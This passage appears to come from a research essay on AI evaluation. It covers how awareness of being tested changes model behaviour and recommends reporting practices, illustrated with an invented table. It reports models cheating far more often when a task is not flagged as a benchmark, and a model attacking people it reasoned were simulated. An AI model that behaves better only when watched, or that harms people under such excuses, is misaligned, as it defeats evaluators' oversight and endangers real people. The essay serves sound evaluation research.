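All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's measurements, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are more aware of their situation than the company's other recent models.

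A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for measurement only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this effect by examining its models' internal activations during automated safety audits. cheema points out that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge model linked signs of test awareness to a specific choice Mythos made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures do not show whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much, and cheema argues that Anthropic should report this.

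A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative. They come from one environment, and the added line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well.

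A model that believes a situation is artificial has a reason to behave well if it expects to be graded, but it can also use that belief to excuse harming people it thinks are fictional. In the simulated versions of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

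None of these studies compares how suspicion of being tested affects a model's answers to safety questions with how it affects the model's actions. A question such as "Is this request harmful?" resembles a test more than an ordinary task does, so models probably suspect a test most of the time when they answer one. The gap between a model's answers and its actions could then depend on how realistic the task is. Suppose Fable 5.2 condemned the shortcut whenever asked about it. An evaluator who announced the benchmark would find actions that contradict its answers in 7% of runs, while an evaluator who did not would find them in 34%.

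A good test result is therefore limited evidence about other settings. A September 2026 addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a lack of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should measure a model's behavior and its judgment on the same items, and add harmless items that look similar. Here is an invented result for a model that receives 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in the same disguises:

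| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the request harmful | 90 | 60 |
| Model gives the help requested | 30 | 75 |
| Model judges the request harmful and still helps | 24 | 37 |

If the test had included only harmful requests, the model would have appeared to recognize harm 90% of the time and to ignore its own judgment in 24 cases. But it also labels most harmless requests harmful when they come in this disguise, so in many of those 24 cases it may have been reacting to the disguise rather than recognizing harm. The model is unsafe either way, because it helped with 30 harmful requests, but a developer would need different remedies for poor judgment and for good judgment that the model ignores.

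The evaluator should label the reply separately from the request. Yang and colleagues do this for 37,660 replies from four models, labeling each "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed". A careful refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe, while a faithful translation of harmful material usually counts as unsafe, even though translation is an innocent task. The model should also judge both the request and its own reply.

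If another model supplies the labels, the evaluator should report that model's mistakes too. None of the seven judges that Yang and colleagues tested was best both at catching unsafe replies and at avoiding false alarms. A single accuracy figure would hide that trade-off, as it did for the validators in UQ. The evaluator should also repeat some items with and without signs that they are part of a test, and ask for verdicts both in a new conversation and in the one that produced the reply.

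An evaluator with access to probabilities can also report the log-odds of each verdict and the total probability of common refusal openings. For closed models, the evaluator should report the number of samples along with the rate, because even if none of 100 independent replies to a request is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.
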